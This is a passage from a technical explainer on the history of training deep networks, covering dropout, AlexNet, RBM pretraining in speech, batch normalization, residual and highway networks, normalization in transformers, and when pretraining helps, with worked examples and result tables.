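The full network predicted this example perfectly, but only because the second unit cancelled part of what the other two contributed. Dropout penalizes this kind of dependence, which Hinton and colleagues call co-adaptation. They argue that co-adapted units tend to fit the training examples but fail on new ones, so it is better for each unit to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units.

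During training, the eight possible combinations of the three units give the next layer totals of 0, 1, −1, 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. After training, all the units stay on and the total is 1, twice that average. Multiplying each outgoing weight by the probability that its unit was present during training corrects this. The halved weights are 0.25, −0.5 and 0.125, and the total becomes 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5.

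If dropout keeps each unit with probability p during training, the trained weights are multiplied by p at test time. Many current implementations instead divide the outputs of the remaining units by p during training, so the weights need no correction later. Without either adjustment, the network can have a low training loss and still predict poorly, because the total inputs to its units are on a different scale at test time than in training.

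A network with n units has 2ⁿ reduced versions, all sharing the same weights. The full network, with its weights rescaled, approximates an average of their predictions. Hinton and colleagues show that with a single hidden layer and an output layer that computes class probabilities, the full network gives exactly the geometric mean of these predictions, rescaled to add up to 1. With more layers, the result is an approximation, but it works well in practice.

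The denoising autoencoder had used similar noise in pretraining, setting randomly chosen inputs to zero. Dropout extends this noise to the hidden layers and applies it during supervised training.

### Dropout compared with pretraining

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) reports results on MNIST without using image geometry or deformed images, so its figures can be compared with the DBN's. Some of its networks also used a max-norm constraint, which caps the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights. The cap allows a very high initial learning rate because it prevents the weights from exploding.

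| Starting weights | Network | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sigmoid, no dropout | 1.60% |
| Random | Sigmoid, dropout | 1.35% |
| Random | ReLU, dropout | 1.25% |
| Random | ReLU, dropout, max-norm | 1.06% |
| Random | The same with two layers of 8,192 units | 0.95% |
| DBN | Sigmoid, no dropout | 1.18% |
| DBN | Sigmoid, dropout | 0.92% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | Sigmoid, no dropout | 0.96% |
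| Deep Boltzmann machine | Sigmoid, dropout | 0.79% |

(A deep Boltzmann machine is a relative of the DBN with two-way connections between all its layers.)

Dropout alone did not make up for the missing pretraining. With sigmoid units and random starting weights, a network trained with dropout had an error of 1.35%, still worse than the 1.18% of a DBN fine-tuned without dropout. Reaching 0.95%, within three images of the DBN fine-tuned with dropout, required ReLUs, the max-norm constraint and a much larger network. That network had more than 65 million weights, about 40 times as many as the DBN. Severe overfitting would be very hard to avoid when training a network of this size on 60,000 images without a strong regularizer.

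This fits the view of Erhan and colleagues that pretraining acts on MNIST mainly as a regularizer. They had found that penalties on large weights could not match it. Similarly, one ReLU network tested by Srivastava and colleagues had an error of 1.62% with an ordinary weight penalty and 1.05% with dropout and max-norm. By 2012, researchers had a general-purpose regularizer, dropout, that could do much of what pretraining had done without a separate training stage. Pretraining still helped, however, since the lowest error of all came from using dropout on a network initialized from a deep Boltzmann machine.

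Pretraining learns a layer's weights with all its inputs present, but dropout removes some of those inputs during fine-tuning. To compensate, Srivastava and colleagues divided the pretrained weights by p, the probability of keeping a unit, before fine-tuning. They also had to lower the learning rate, because at the rates that suited random starting weights, dropout erased what the network had learned in pretraining.

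Dropout helped outside MNIST as well, in networks that all started from random weights:

| Task | Best comparable network without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photographs | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 14.98% | 12.61% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| Topics of news stories | 31.05% | 29.62% |

The gain from dropout depends on how much the network overfits. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a large network on only 100 or 500 digits, dropout did not help, because the network could memorize so few examples despite the noise. As they added more digits, the gain grew, then shrank once there were enough data to limit overfitting.

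Training and test error together show whether the dropout rate is right. If training error is near zero and test error is much higher, the network can probably use more dropout. If both are high, too few units remain to fit the data. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests on MNIST, test error was about the same when the probability of keeping a unit, p, was anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, so the setting needs little tuning. Dropout does lengthen training. An early ImageNet network took about four days to train with dropout and two without.

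### The ImageNet network of 2012

The annual ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, in 1,000 classes. Because many photographs contain several objects, the contest measured top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the network's five best guesses.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the convolutional network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. If each card was about 40 times as fast as a processor, as in the MNIST experiments, a single processor would have needed more than a year.

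ReLUs shortened the training. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times as fast as the same network with tanh units.

Data augmentation was simpler than on MNIST. The program cut random 224-by-224-pixel patches from 256-by-256-pixel images and mirrored half of them. It also varied the colours slightly, which lowered the error by more than one percentage point. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that without the patches, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks.

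The network used **dropout** in its first two fully connected layers, which held most of the weights. Hinton and colleagues had already tested dropout on an earlier version of the network, using the 2010 contest data. The network's top guess was wrong for 48.6% of images without dropout and 42.4% with it. According to their appendix, the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because these overfitted badly. So the gain came from both dropout and the layers it made usable.

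On the 2010 data, the final network had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier method. Srivastava and colleagues report that averaging five such networks gave a top-5 error of 16.4% in the 2012 contest, while the best systems built on hand-designed image features had about 26%. Adding two networks pretrained on a larger part of ImageNet reduced the error to 15.3%. Unlike pretraining with restricted Boltzmann machines, their pretraining used labels and trained all the layers together.

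None of the networks had any unsupervised pretraining. Krizhevsky and colleagues left it out to simplify their experiments, although they expected it to help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labels. Their result showed that the most successful vision system of its time could do without RBMs, but it isn't a clean test of pretraining, because convolutional networks had been learning from random weights since 1989.

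Hinton and colleagues still had to try different variances for the starting weights of the early ImageNet network until one worked, which usually took a few attempts. They set the hidden biases to 1 so that the ReLUs would be on at the start.

### Speech recognition from 2009 to 2013

RBM pretraining had its greatest practical success in speech recognition. Most recognizers at the time had two main parts. A hidden Markov model described how speech sounds follow one another, and an acoustic model scored how well each short stretch of sound, or frame, matched each state of the hidden Markov model. The standard acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the typical sound of a state as a sum of bell curves. A deep network can replace it by taking a window of neighbouring frames and computing a probability for every state.

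In 2009, Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed showed that a network pretrained with RBMs recognized phones, the individual sounds of speech, better than existing methods. They used TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers reading short sentences. Its training set contains only about three hours of speech.

Two years later, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) applied the method to telephone conversations. A well-trained Gaussian mixture system had a word error rate of 27.4%, and the pretrained network lowered it by a third, to 18.5%. Such a large gain on a difficult task made deep networks hard to ignore. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared view of four research groups that deep networks outperformed Gaussian mixtures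 on a variety of tests. The same year, according to Hinton's Nobel lecture, a system based on stacked RBMs went into production at Google and improved speech recognition on Android phones.

The comparison with Gaussian mixtures shows what deep networks were worth, but it does not show how much of the gain came from pretraining. The TIMIT results that Srivastava and colleagues collected give some idea:

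| Network | Phone error without dropout | Phone error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, 6 layers | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Pretrained with RBMs, 4 layers | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Pretrained with RBMs, 6 layers | 22.4% | – |
| Pretrained with RBMs, 8 layers | 20.7% | 19.7% |

With three hours of speech and no dropout, pretraining lowered the error of a six-layer network by only one point. With dropout, the pretrained networks had an error about two points lower than those without pretraining, although the networks differed in depth. Dropout therefore did not replace pretraining on this amount of data.

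Larger tasks had far more labels. Dahl, Tara Sainath and Hinton (2013), in *Improving Deep Neural Networks for LVCSR Using Rectified Linear Units and Dropout*, used 50 hours of broadcast news. ReLUs with dropout gave a modest relative improvement of 4.2% over a network with sigmoid units, which would reduce a word error rate of 20% to about 19.2%. Because the experiment changed both the units and the regularizer, the result alone is little evidence about pretraining. Maas and colleagues provided stronger evidence. Without any pretraining, their ReLU networks beat sigmoidal ones on 300 hours of telephone speech.

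By 2013, leading speech researchers had concluded that pretraining was unnecessary when there was a very large amount of labelled data. They added that the random starting weights had to be scaled so that the first error signals were neither very large nor very small, a problem Glorot and Bengio had worked on. Speech groups therefore gave up RBMs within about a year of putting them into production.

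### Were the RBMs needed?

In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, Hinton called RBMs "historical enzymes" because they took researchers from thinking that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, after which RBMs were no longer needed. His slides date this period from 2006 to 2011. Cireşan and colleagues instead stressed computing power. They wrote in 2010 that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, and that this progress might matter more than advances in algorithms.

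The two claims are partly compatible. An enzyme speeds up a reaction that could also happen without it, so by comparing RBMs to enzymes, Hinton concedes that deep networks did not strictly require them. His claim is about history, while Cireşan and colleagues are making a claim about what limits performance.

The emphasis on hardware is convincing for ImageNet. Convolutional networks and backpropagation were more than 20 years old, but researchers had lacked a large labelled data set and the computing power to train on it within days. ReLUs and dropout helped considerably, though hardly anyone could have tried them at this scale without graphics cards.

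The MNIST result is weaker support than it looks. The record took five days on a graphics card, but Cireşan and colleagues mention that their networks got below 1% error in less than two hours. That would have taken at most 80 hours on the same computer's processor. Hinton, Osindero and Teh's DBN had taken about a week of computing in 2006, and the elastic distortions dated from 2003. A patient researcher could probably have shown a few years earlier, without a graphics card, that a deep, fully connected network learns by plain backpropagation. Cireşan and colleagues wondered why there was no literature on this. One reason they gave was that deep networks did not seem to work any better than shallow ones, which is the belief Hinton says RBMs overturned.

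More computing power also could not make up for poor initial weights. The deep autoencoder of 2006 failed to learn when it started from small random weights, even after prolonged training.

The dates fit Hinton's account best in speech, where RBM-pretrained networks came first at every stage from the phone-recognition results of 2009 to the products of 2012. The shift away from pretraining was less uniform than his end date of 2011 suggests. Plain backpropagation held the MNIST record by 2010, while his group still pretrained all its TIMIT networks for the 2012 dropout paper.

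Hinton also gives RBMs some credit that belongs to layer-wise pretraining in general. He says Bengio's and LeCun's laboratories used stacks of RBMs too. But Bengio's group had shown by 2007 that autoencoders worked nearly as well, and LeCun's group used a sparse encoder and decoder to pretrain the convolutional network that reached 0.39% error on MNIST. Without RBMs, one of these methods might have served the same purpose.

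The best argument for the enzyme comparison may be that much of the work that made RBMs unnecessary began as an attempt to explain or improve on what they did. Glorot and Bengio studied starting weights to find out why deep networks failed without pretraining. Nair and Hinton first used ReLUs to improve RBMs, and Martens tested his optimizer on the autoencoders that had seemed to need pretraining.

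## Training networks with tens or hundreds of layers

By early 2015, researchers could train networks of 20 or 30 layers from well-scaled random weights, but adding more layers did not reliably improve results. Beyond some depth, even the training error went up. Normalization layers and residual connections largely solved this problem, and nearly all large networks, including language models, now use both.

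### The degradation problem

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared an 18-layer and a 34-layer "plain" convolutional network, in which each layer feeds only the next, on ImageNet. The top guess was wrong for 27.94% of the validation images with 18 layers and for 28.54% with 34. The difference is small, but the deeper network also had a higher training error throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20, and with 110 layers the error was above 60%.

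Overfitting cannot explain the 34-layer network's higher training error, because an overfitted network has a low training error. A lack of capacity cannot explain it either, because the 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and using the rest to pass their input on unchanged. Training did not find this solution. Kaiming He and colleagues call this the degradation problem.

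They also doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because both networks used batch normalization and the gradients had a healthy size in all layers. Training for three times as long did not help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not explain why. The gradients may have had the right size but carried little information. Saxe and colleagues had shown that an error signal can keep its average size through many random layers and still lose nearly all its detail.

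### Batch normalization line by line

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, placed a normalization step between a unit's total input and its activation function. For one unit and a mini-batch of m examples, with total inputs x₁ to x_m, the steps are:

1. Compute the mean: μ = (1/m) Σ x_i
2. Compute the variance: σ² = (1/m) Σ (x_i − μ)²
3. Normalize each value: x̂_i = (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero
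4. Scale and shift the result: y_i = γx̂_i + β

The network learns γ and β through backpropagation, along with the weights. They let it undo the normalization where that is useful, since setting γ = σ and β = μ restores the original values. Without them, normalization would confine a sigmoid unit to the nearly linear middle of its curve.

In a mini-batch of four examples, with γ = 2 and β = 1, the mean is 10 and the variance is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25.

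| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total input | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Minus the mean | −7 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Scaled and shifted | −1.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

Multiplying all the unit's weights by ten would change the total inputs to 30, 90, 110 and 170 but leave the normalized values the same. The gradient of each weight would be a tenth as large. Badly scaled starting weights therefore interfere less with training, and weights that have grown large get smaller updates. The unit's bias has no effect because step 1 subtracts it, so β takes its place.

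The backward pass has to account for how μ and σ depend on the weights. In early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy computed them outside the gradient step, and the model diverged. An update would raise a bias, but the normalization would cancel the change and leave the loss the same, so the next update would raise the bias again.

During training, a unit's output for one example depends on the rest of the mini-batch. If the fourth total input were 37 instead of 17, the normalized value of the first example would change from −1.4 to −0.92. This dependence acts as noise, which Ioffe and Szegedy found to reduce overfitting. In use, the prediction for an image should not depend on the other images in the same batch, so the network uses fixed averages of the mean and variance from training. If these averages are 10 and 25, steps 3 and 4 reduce to y = 0.4x − 3.

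### The gain in training speed

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, a convolutional network for ImageNet. The table shows how many updates each version needed to reach 72.2% accuracy, the original network's best result.

| Version | Updates to 72.2% (millions) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 13.3 | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 | 73.0% |
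| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 | 74.8% |

The widely quoted 14-fold speed-up is for the third version. Batch normalization alone sped up training by a factor of 2.3. The "other changes" included removing dropout, weakening the weight penalty and distorting the images less, all of which batch normalization was supposed to make possible. The original network could not train at five times its usual learning rate, because its weights grew until they exceeded the largest number the computer could represent.

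Batch normalization also made sigmoid units usable in a deep network. An Inception network with sigmoid units reached 69.8% accuracy with batch normalization but never did better than chance without it.

### The dispute over why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that every update to the lower layers changes the distribution of inputs to the layers above, which then have to adapt. They named this internal covariate shift and credited the success of their method, batch normalization, to reducing it. As evidence, they tracked a typical unit in a small MNIST network and found that its inputs drifted much less with batch normalization.

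In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and, after each batch normalization layer, added random noise with a nonzero mean and a variance other than 1, both of which changed at every update. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without batch normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. Adding the same noise to the network without batch normalization stopped it from training at all.

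Random noise may differ from the systematic drift that updates cause, but Santurkar and colleagues also measured the effect of updates in a second experiment. They computed a layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it, and took the difference as a measure of the shift. Batch normalization left this difference about the same or made it larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the two gradients were almost identical without batch normalization and almost unrelated with it, although the network with batch normalization learned far better.

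Their alternative is that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother, so that the gradient at one point remains a good guide some distance away and larger steps are safe. When they moved along the gradient early in training, the gradient changed by up to almost two orders of magnitude less with batch normalization. They also derived a bound for adding the layer after one layer of weights. If g is the gradient with respect to a unit's total inputs without normalization, then with it the squared length of the gradient is at most

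(γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − a² − b²)

Here a is the part of g that would shift all the inputs in the mini-batch together, and b is the part that would stretch them apart. Normalization undoes both changes, so neither part remains in the gradient.

The evidence against internal covariate shift is stronger than the evidence for smoothness. In the noise experiment, batch normalization still helped training even though the added noise had increased the shift. For smoothness, Santurkar and colleagues mainly showed that it accompanies faster training. Three other ways of normalizing activations smoothed the surface and sped up training about as much. This fits their account, but these methods share other properties, such as insensitivity to the scale of the weights, that could also explain the speedup. The bound also guarantees a smaller gradient only if γ is not much larger than σ.

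In *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) still describe batch normalization as not well understood. They reject a further explanation, that it works by keeping the representations of different examples from collapsing into a few directions before training. A ReLU network without batch normalization did start in this collapsed state, but it still reached high training accuracy when its initial weights had a variance of 2/n, which suits ReLUs.

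### Residual connections

Batch normalization did not cure degradation, since the plain 34-layer network already used it. He and colleagues' remedy was to add the input of a block of two or three layers to its output:

y = x + F(x)

The layers in the block then only have to learn F, the difference between the desired output and the input. If a block works best by passing its input on unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero, which is much easier than learning to copy the input through several nonlinear layers. The addition needs no extra weights and hardly any computation.

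The derivative shows what happens to the error signal. For a single number x, the derivative of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x). Through two blocks, the chain rule gives

(1 + F₁′)(1 + F₂′) = 1 + F₁′ + F₂′ + F₁′F₂′

The 1 comes from the route that bypasses both blocks, and it stays 1 however many blocks there are. Suppose 50 blocks each have a slope F′ of 0.01. Without the shortcuts, the error signal would shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. With them, it grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Slopes of 0.1 would multiply it by 117, so residual networks still need something to control the signal's scale.

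The same team gave the general formula in a follow-up, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). For a loss L, a lower block input x_a and a higher one x_b,

∂L/∂x_a = ∂L/∂x_b × (1 + ∂/∂x_a Σ F_i(x_i))

where the sum runs over the blocks in between. The error signal at x_a could vanish only if the second term were −1 for every example, which is very unlikely. The formula is exact only if nothing but addition happens on the direct route. The 2015 design applied a ReLU after each addition.

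On ImageNet, depth now helped:

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 152 | – | 21.43% |

With 18 layers, the shortcuts sped up training but hardly changed the final error. With 34 layers, they lowered both training and validation error. At each depth, the networks with and without shortcuts had the same number of weights, so extra weights can't explain the differences. An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, compared with 15.3% for the winning AlexNet entry three years earlier.

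Adding layers did not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 110 layers had a test error of 6.43%. One with 1,202 layers fitted the training images almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

In 2016 they tested how clean the direct route has to be, using a network with 110 layers and 54 blocks on CIFAR-10.

| What the shortcut does | Test error |
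|---|---|
| Passes x unchanged | 6.61% |
| Multiplies x by a learned gate | 8.70% |
| Applies a learned 1-by-1 convolution | 12.22% |
| Halves x, with F(x) halved too | 12.35% |
| Halves x, with F(x) unchanged | Over 20% |

Halving the signal 54 times shrinks it by a factor of about 10¹⁶. The result for the convolution is more surprising, because a convolution can learn to copy its input. Its training error was also higher, so training failed to find a solution that the network could represent, as happens with plain networks.

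### Highway networks and the question of priority

Seven months before the residual network, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had reported that networks with hundreds of layers can learn directly by gradient descent. (This is Rupesh Srivastava, not the Nitish Srivastava of the dropout papers.) A highway layer computes

y = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

where H is an ordinary layer and the gate T is a sigmoid unit with its own weights. When T is near 0, the layer copies its input, and when T is near 1, it transforms it. The gate's bias starts out negative. With a bias of −2, the layer at first copies about 88% of its input.

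The full paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), compared highway networks with plain networks on MNIST, trying 100 random settings for each. Plain networks trained well with 10 or 20 layers and much worse with 50 or 100, even though their starting weights were well scaled. Highway networks with 50 and 100 layers did about as well as those with 10 and 20. At 100 layers, the highway network's training loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

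Schmidhuber's group claims priority based on this work. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) describes a residual network as a highway network with both gates fixed at 1, and traces the principle to the long short-term memory of 1997. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) gives a timeline of the idea and points out that a paper on residual networks is now the most cited scientific article of the century.

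He and colleagues called highway networks "concurrent" work. They objected that a gate can close the shortcut, and that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers. Schmidhuber's group was the first of the two to train very deep feedforward networks through shortcuts. But in the networks it tested, the two gates always added up to 1, so both routes could not be fully open at once. He and colleagues found the simpler design that almost everyone now uses, and showed that with it, adding layers improved accuracy on a large task.

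Removing one layer from a trained highway or residual network usually does little harm, whereas removing any one layer from a trained 15-layer plain network raises its error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, the level of guessing. The highway and residual results are hard to explain if each layer builds new features from those of the layer below. Greff and colleagues conclude that successive blocks refine the same features instead of replacing them. In three of the four stages of a 50-layer residual network, they found that early blocks' estimates of the stage's final features were right on average and became more precise from block to block.

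### The recipe in transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, represents each token as a list of numbers. Its blocks alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and small feedforward networks, which process each token separately. Each attention layer and each feedforward network has its own residual connection.

Transformers mostly use layer normalization. It follows the same four steps as batch normalization, but takes the mean and variance over the numbers that represent one token, so the result doesn't depend on other examples and is the same in training and in use. For a token with the values 3, 9, 11 and 17, the normalized values are again −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. RMSNorm, a simpler version, doesn't subtract the mean and divides the values by the square root of their average square, here 11.2, which gives 0.27, 0.80, 0.98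 and 1.52. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the language models that use RMSNorm.

The normalization layer can come after the addition or before the block:

- After: x_new = Norm(x + F(x))
- Before: x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

The original transformer of 2017 normalized after adding a block's output F(x) to its input x, while most large language models now normalize before the block. Normalizing after the addition rescales the signal on the direct route. If x and F(x) are independent and both have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2, so each normalization divides the direct signal by √2. After 48 additions, the direct signal is about 17 million times weaker. Signals through the blocks can compensate, but whether they do depends on the weights. Normalizing before the block leaves the direct signal unchanged,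 but the running sum grows with depth, so later blocks change it proportionally less, and the network needs one more normalization before its output.

The 2016 experiments on residual networks support the same conclusion. With 110 layers, batch normalization after the addition raised the error from 6.61% to 8.17%, while moving both normalization and ReLU to the start of the block lowered it to 6.37%. Using the second arrangement, He and colleagues trained a 1,001-layer network to an error of 4.62%. These experiments used image networks with batch normalization, so they are only indirect evidence about transformers.

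### Training without normalization

Zhu and colleagues plotted the outputs of layer normalization in trained transformers against its inputs and found S-shaped curves much like tanh. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part of the curves, and the layer squashed the rest.

RMSNorm produces such a curve because a large value also increases the number that RMSNorm divides by. In the example above, raising the last value from 17 to 1,000 raises its normalized value only from 1.52 to 2.00. With n values per token, no output can exceed √n. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives tanh from RMSNorm through a simplification, and proposes a related function that treats extreme values more like normalization does.

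Zhu and colleagues replaced every normalization layer with what they call Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number per layer. It computes no means or variances. An image transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet with it and 82.3% with layer normalization. LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, ended with training losses within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm. The language models needed some care, however. The best starting value of α depended on the width of the model and differed between attention and the other parts.

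Training diverged when the researchers removed only the tanh, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points when they removed only α. During training, α stayed close to the inverse of the activations' standard deviation, so the network learned roughly the scale a normalization layer would have computed.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a search for a better function that led to Derf(x) = erf(αx + s), another S-shaped curve. Derf outperformed layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA, mostly because it generalized better rather than fitting the training data more closely.

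*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) shows theoretically that a transformer layer without layer normalization cannot learn to perform one step of the power method exactly, even when trained on the correct results of that step. The power method finds the main direction of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. This rescaling is itself a normalization, so the result is little evidence about language or image tasks.

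Several parts of the 2015 recipe have therefore proved removable, at least in some networks:

- **Batch statistics.** Layer normalization works without them.
- **Subtracting the mean.** RMSNorm leaves it out.
- **Computed statistics of any kind.** Dynamic Tanh and Derf do without them in transformers. Zhu and colleagues found that Dynamic Tanh struggles to replace batch normalization in classic residual networks, but note that others have trained such networks without normalization by combining special starting weights, constraints on the weights and a cap on the gradients. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) proposes a single normalization-free design for both convolutional networks and transformers.
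- **Gates on the shortcut.** Residual networks work better without them.

Careful weight initialization alone has been a poor substitute for normalization. In image transformers, two initialization-based methods reached 77.2% and 74.1% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for layer normalization. Networks also need a way to keep activations in range throughout training. Residual connections have been harder to replace than normalization, although Zhu and colleagues mention work on transformer blocks that depend on them less.

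### Recognizing instability

Some failures are specific to very deep networks or to normalization.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training error is higher than in a shallower network | Degradation | Add residual connections, or remove any scaling from the shortcut |
| Error stays at the level of guessing for the first epochs | Learning rate too high at the start | Begin with a lower rate |
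| Accuracy rises, then collapses | Activations grow without limit | Normalize or squash them |
| A bias keeps growing while the loss stays the same | The backward pass ignores the normalization | Include the mean and variance in the gradient |
| Good results on training batches, poor ones on the same images in use | Stored averages do not match the mini-batches | Recompute the averages, or use larger mini-batches |

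Kaiming He and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.1 was slightly too high to start training their 110-layer network. They used 0.01 until the training error fell below 80%, which took about 400 updates, and then raised it to 0.1.

A network can improve early in training and still diverge later. One network that Zhu and colleagues trained without the tanh reached 61% accuracy before it diverged. They also found that larger models diverge more easily, with or without normalization layers, so a learning rate that is safe in a small trial may be too high for the full-sized network.

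## Deciding when to pretrain and when to train layer by layer

Very deep networks with normalization layers and residual connections can start training from random weights, without pretraining. Developers of today's large language models still begin with a stage they call pretraining. These facts are compatible because the 2006 procedure combined three separate choices: learning from unlabelled data first, training one layer at a time, and using an explicit probabilistic model of the inputs, such as an RBM.

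| Method | Unlabelled data first | Each layer trained separately | Probabilistic model of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBN, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stacked autoencoders, 2007 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervised layer-by-layer training, 2007 | No | Yes | No |
| ImageNet network, 2012 | No | No | No |
| Language models today | Yes | No | Yes, but not an RBM |

By 2013, researchers in image and speech recognition had largely stopped using restricted Boltzmann machines, pretraining on unlabelled data, and training networks layer by layer. Learning from unlabelled data has since returned on a very large scale, while layer-by-layer training is still used mainly in research.

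### How the number of labels matters

By the end of 2013, Saxe and colleagues considered pretraining unnecessary for top results, but concluded from published experiments that it still helped optimization and generalization. In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (2014), Paine, Khorrami and colleagues tested how much this benefit depended on the number of labels. They pretrained a small convolutional ReLU network as a stack of autoencoders on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned it with labels for 1,000 to 50,000 of those images.

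With 1,000 labelled images and 50 unlabelled images for each labelled one, pretraining raised accuracy by 4.1 points from 44.3%. Data augmentation alone added 2.7 points, and dropout alone added 0.6. All three together added 15.9 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The benefit of pretraining shrank quickly as the number of labels grew, and with all 50,000 labels it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

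The small loss with all the labels is less certain than the gain with few labels. In a comparison with a slightly different set-up, Paine and colleagues found that pretraining still added 0.9 points with all the labels. They describe the pattern in terms of the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images, but they kept the unlabelled set fixed, so the number of labels changed along with the ratio. With all 50,000 labels, the two sets also contained the same images, so pretraining used no additional images. The experiment therefore does not show what happens with a million labels and 50 million unlabelled images.

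### Object detectors from random weights

Meanwhile, another kind of pretraining had become standard in computer vision. Researchers trained all layers of a network together to classify labeled ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned the network for other tasks, such as object detection, which involves drawing a box around each object and naming it.

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) trained object detectors on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects, starting from either random or pretrained weights. The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and placing boxes around them accurately.

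| COCO training images | Random start | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Detectors trained from random initialization needed normalization layers that work with small mini-batches, and much more training, to match the pretrained ones. On the full data set, they were 3.5 points behind after 180,000 updates and caught up only after about 540,000. The extra training is fair because the pretrained detectors had already trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs for about 100 epochs. Including pretraining, each method processed around nine trillion pixels.

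With 1,000 images, the pretrained and randomly initialized detectors reached the same training loss, so the pretrained one scored higher only because it generalized better. This fits the view of pretraining as a regularizer. Tuning the settings for the randomly initialized detector raised its score to only 5.4.

The number of images is only a rough guide to how much supervision a data set provides. On PASCAL VOC, another detection data set, the model trained from a random start stayed five points behind the pretrained one despite 15,000 training images. He and colleagues suspect that this is because VOC has fewer categories than COCO and only 2.3 labelled objects per image, compared with about seven in COCO.

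Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, repeated the comparison with a stronger network and more data augmentation. With a fifth of the COCO labels, ImageNet pretraining added 2.6 points. With all the labels, it added 0.3 points under the weakest augmentation and subtracted 1.0 under the strongest. Pretraining on ImageNet without labels also lowered the score in that last setting.

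Self-training made better use of the same photographs. A detector trained on COCO marked the objects it found in the ImageNet photographs, and a new detector then learned from both sets. This improved results by 3.4 points with a fifth of the labels and 1.3 points with all of them. One likely reason is that self-training teaches the network to place boxes, which the task requires, whereas ImageNet pretraining teaches it to name the main object.

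### Newer evidence

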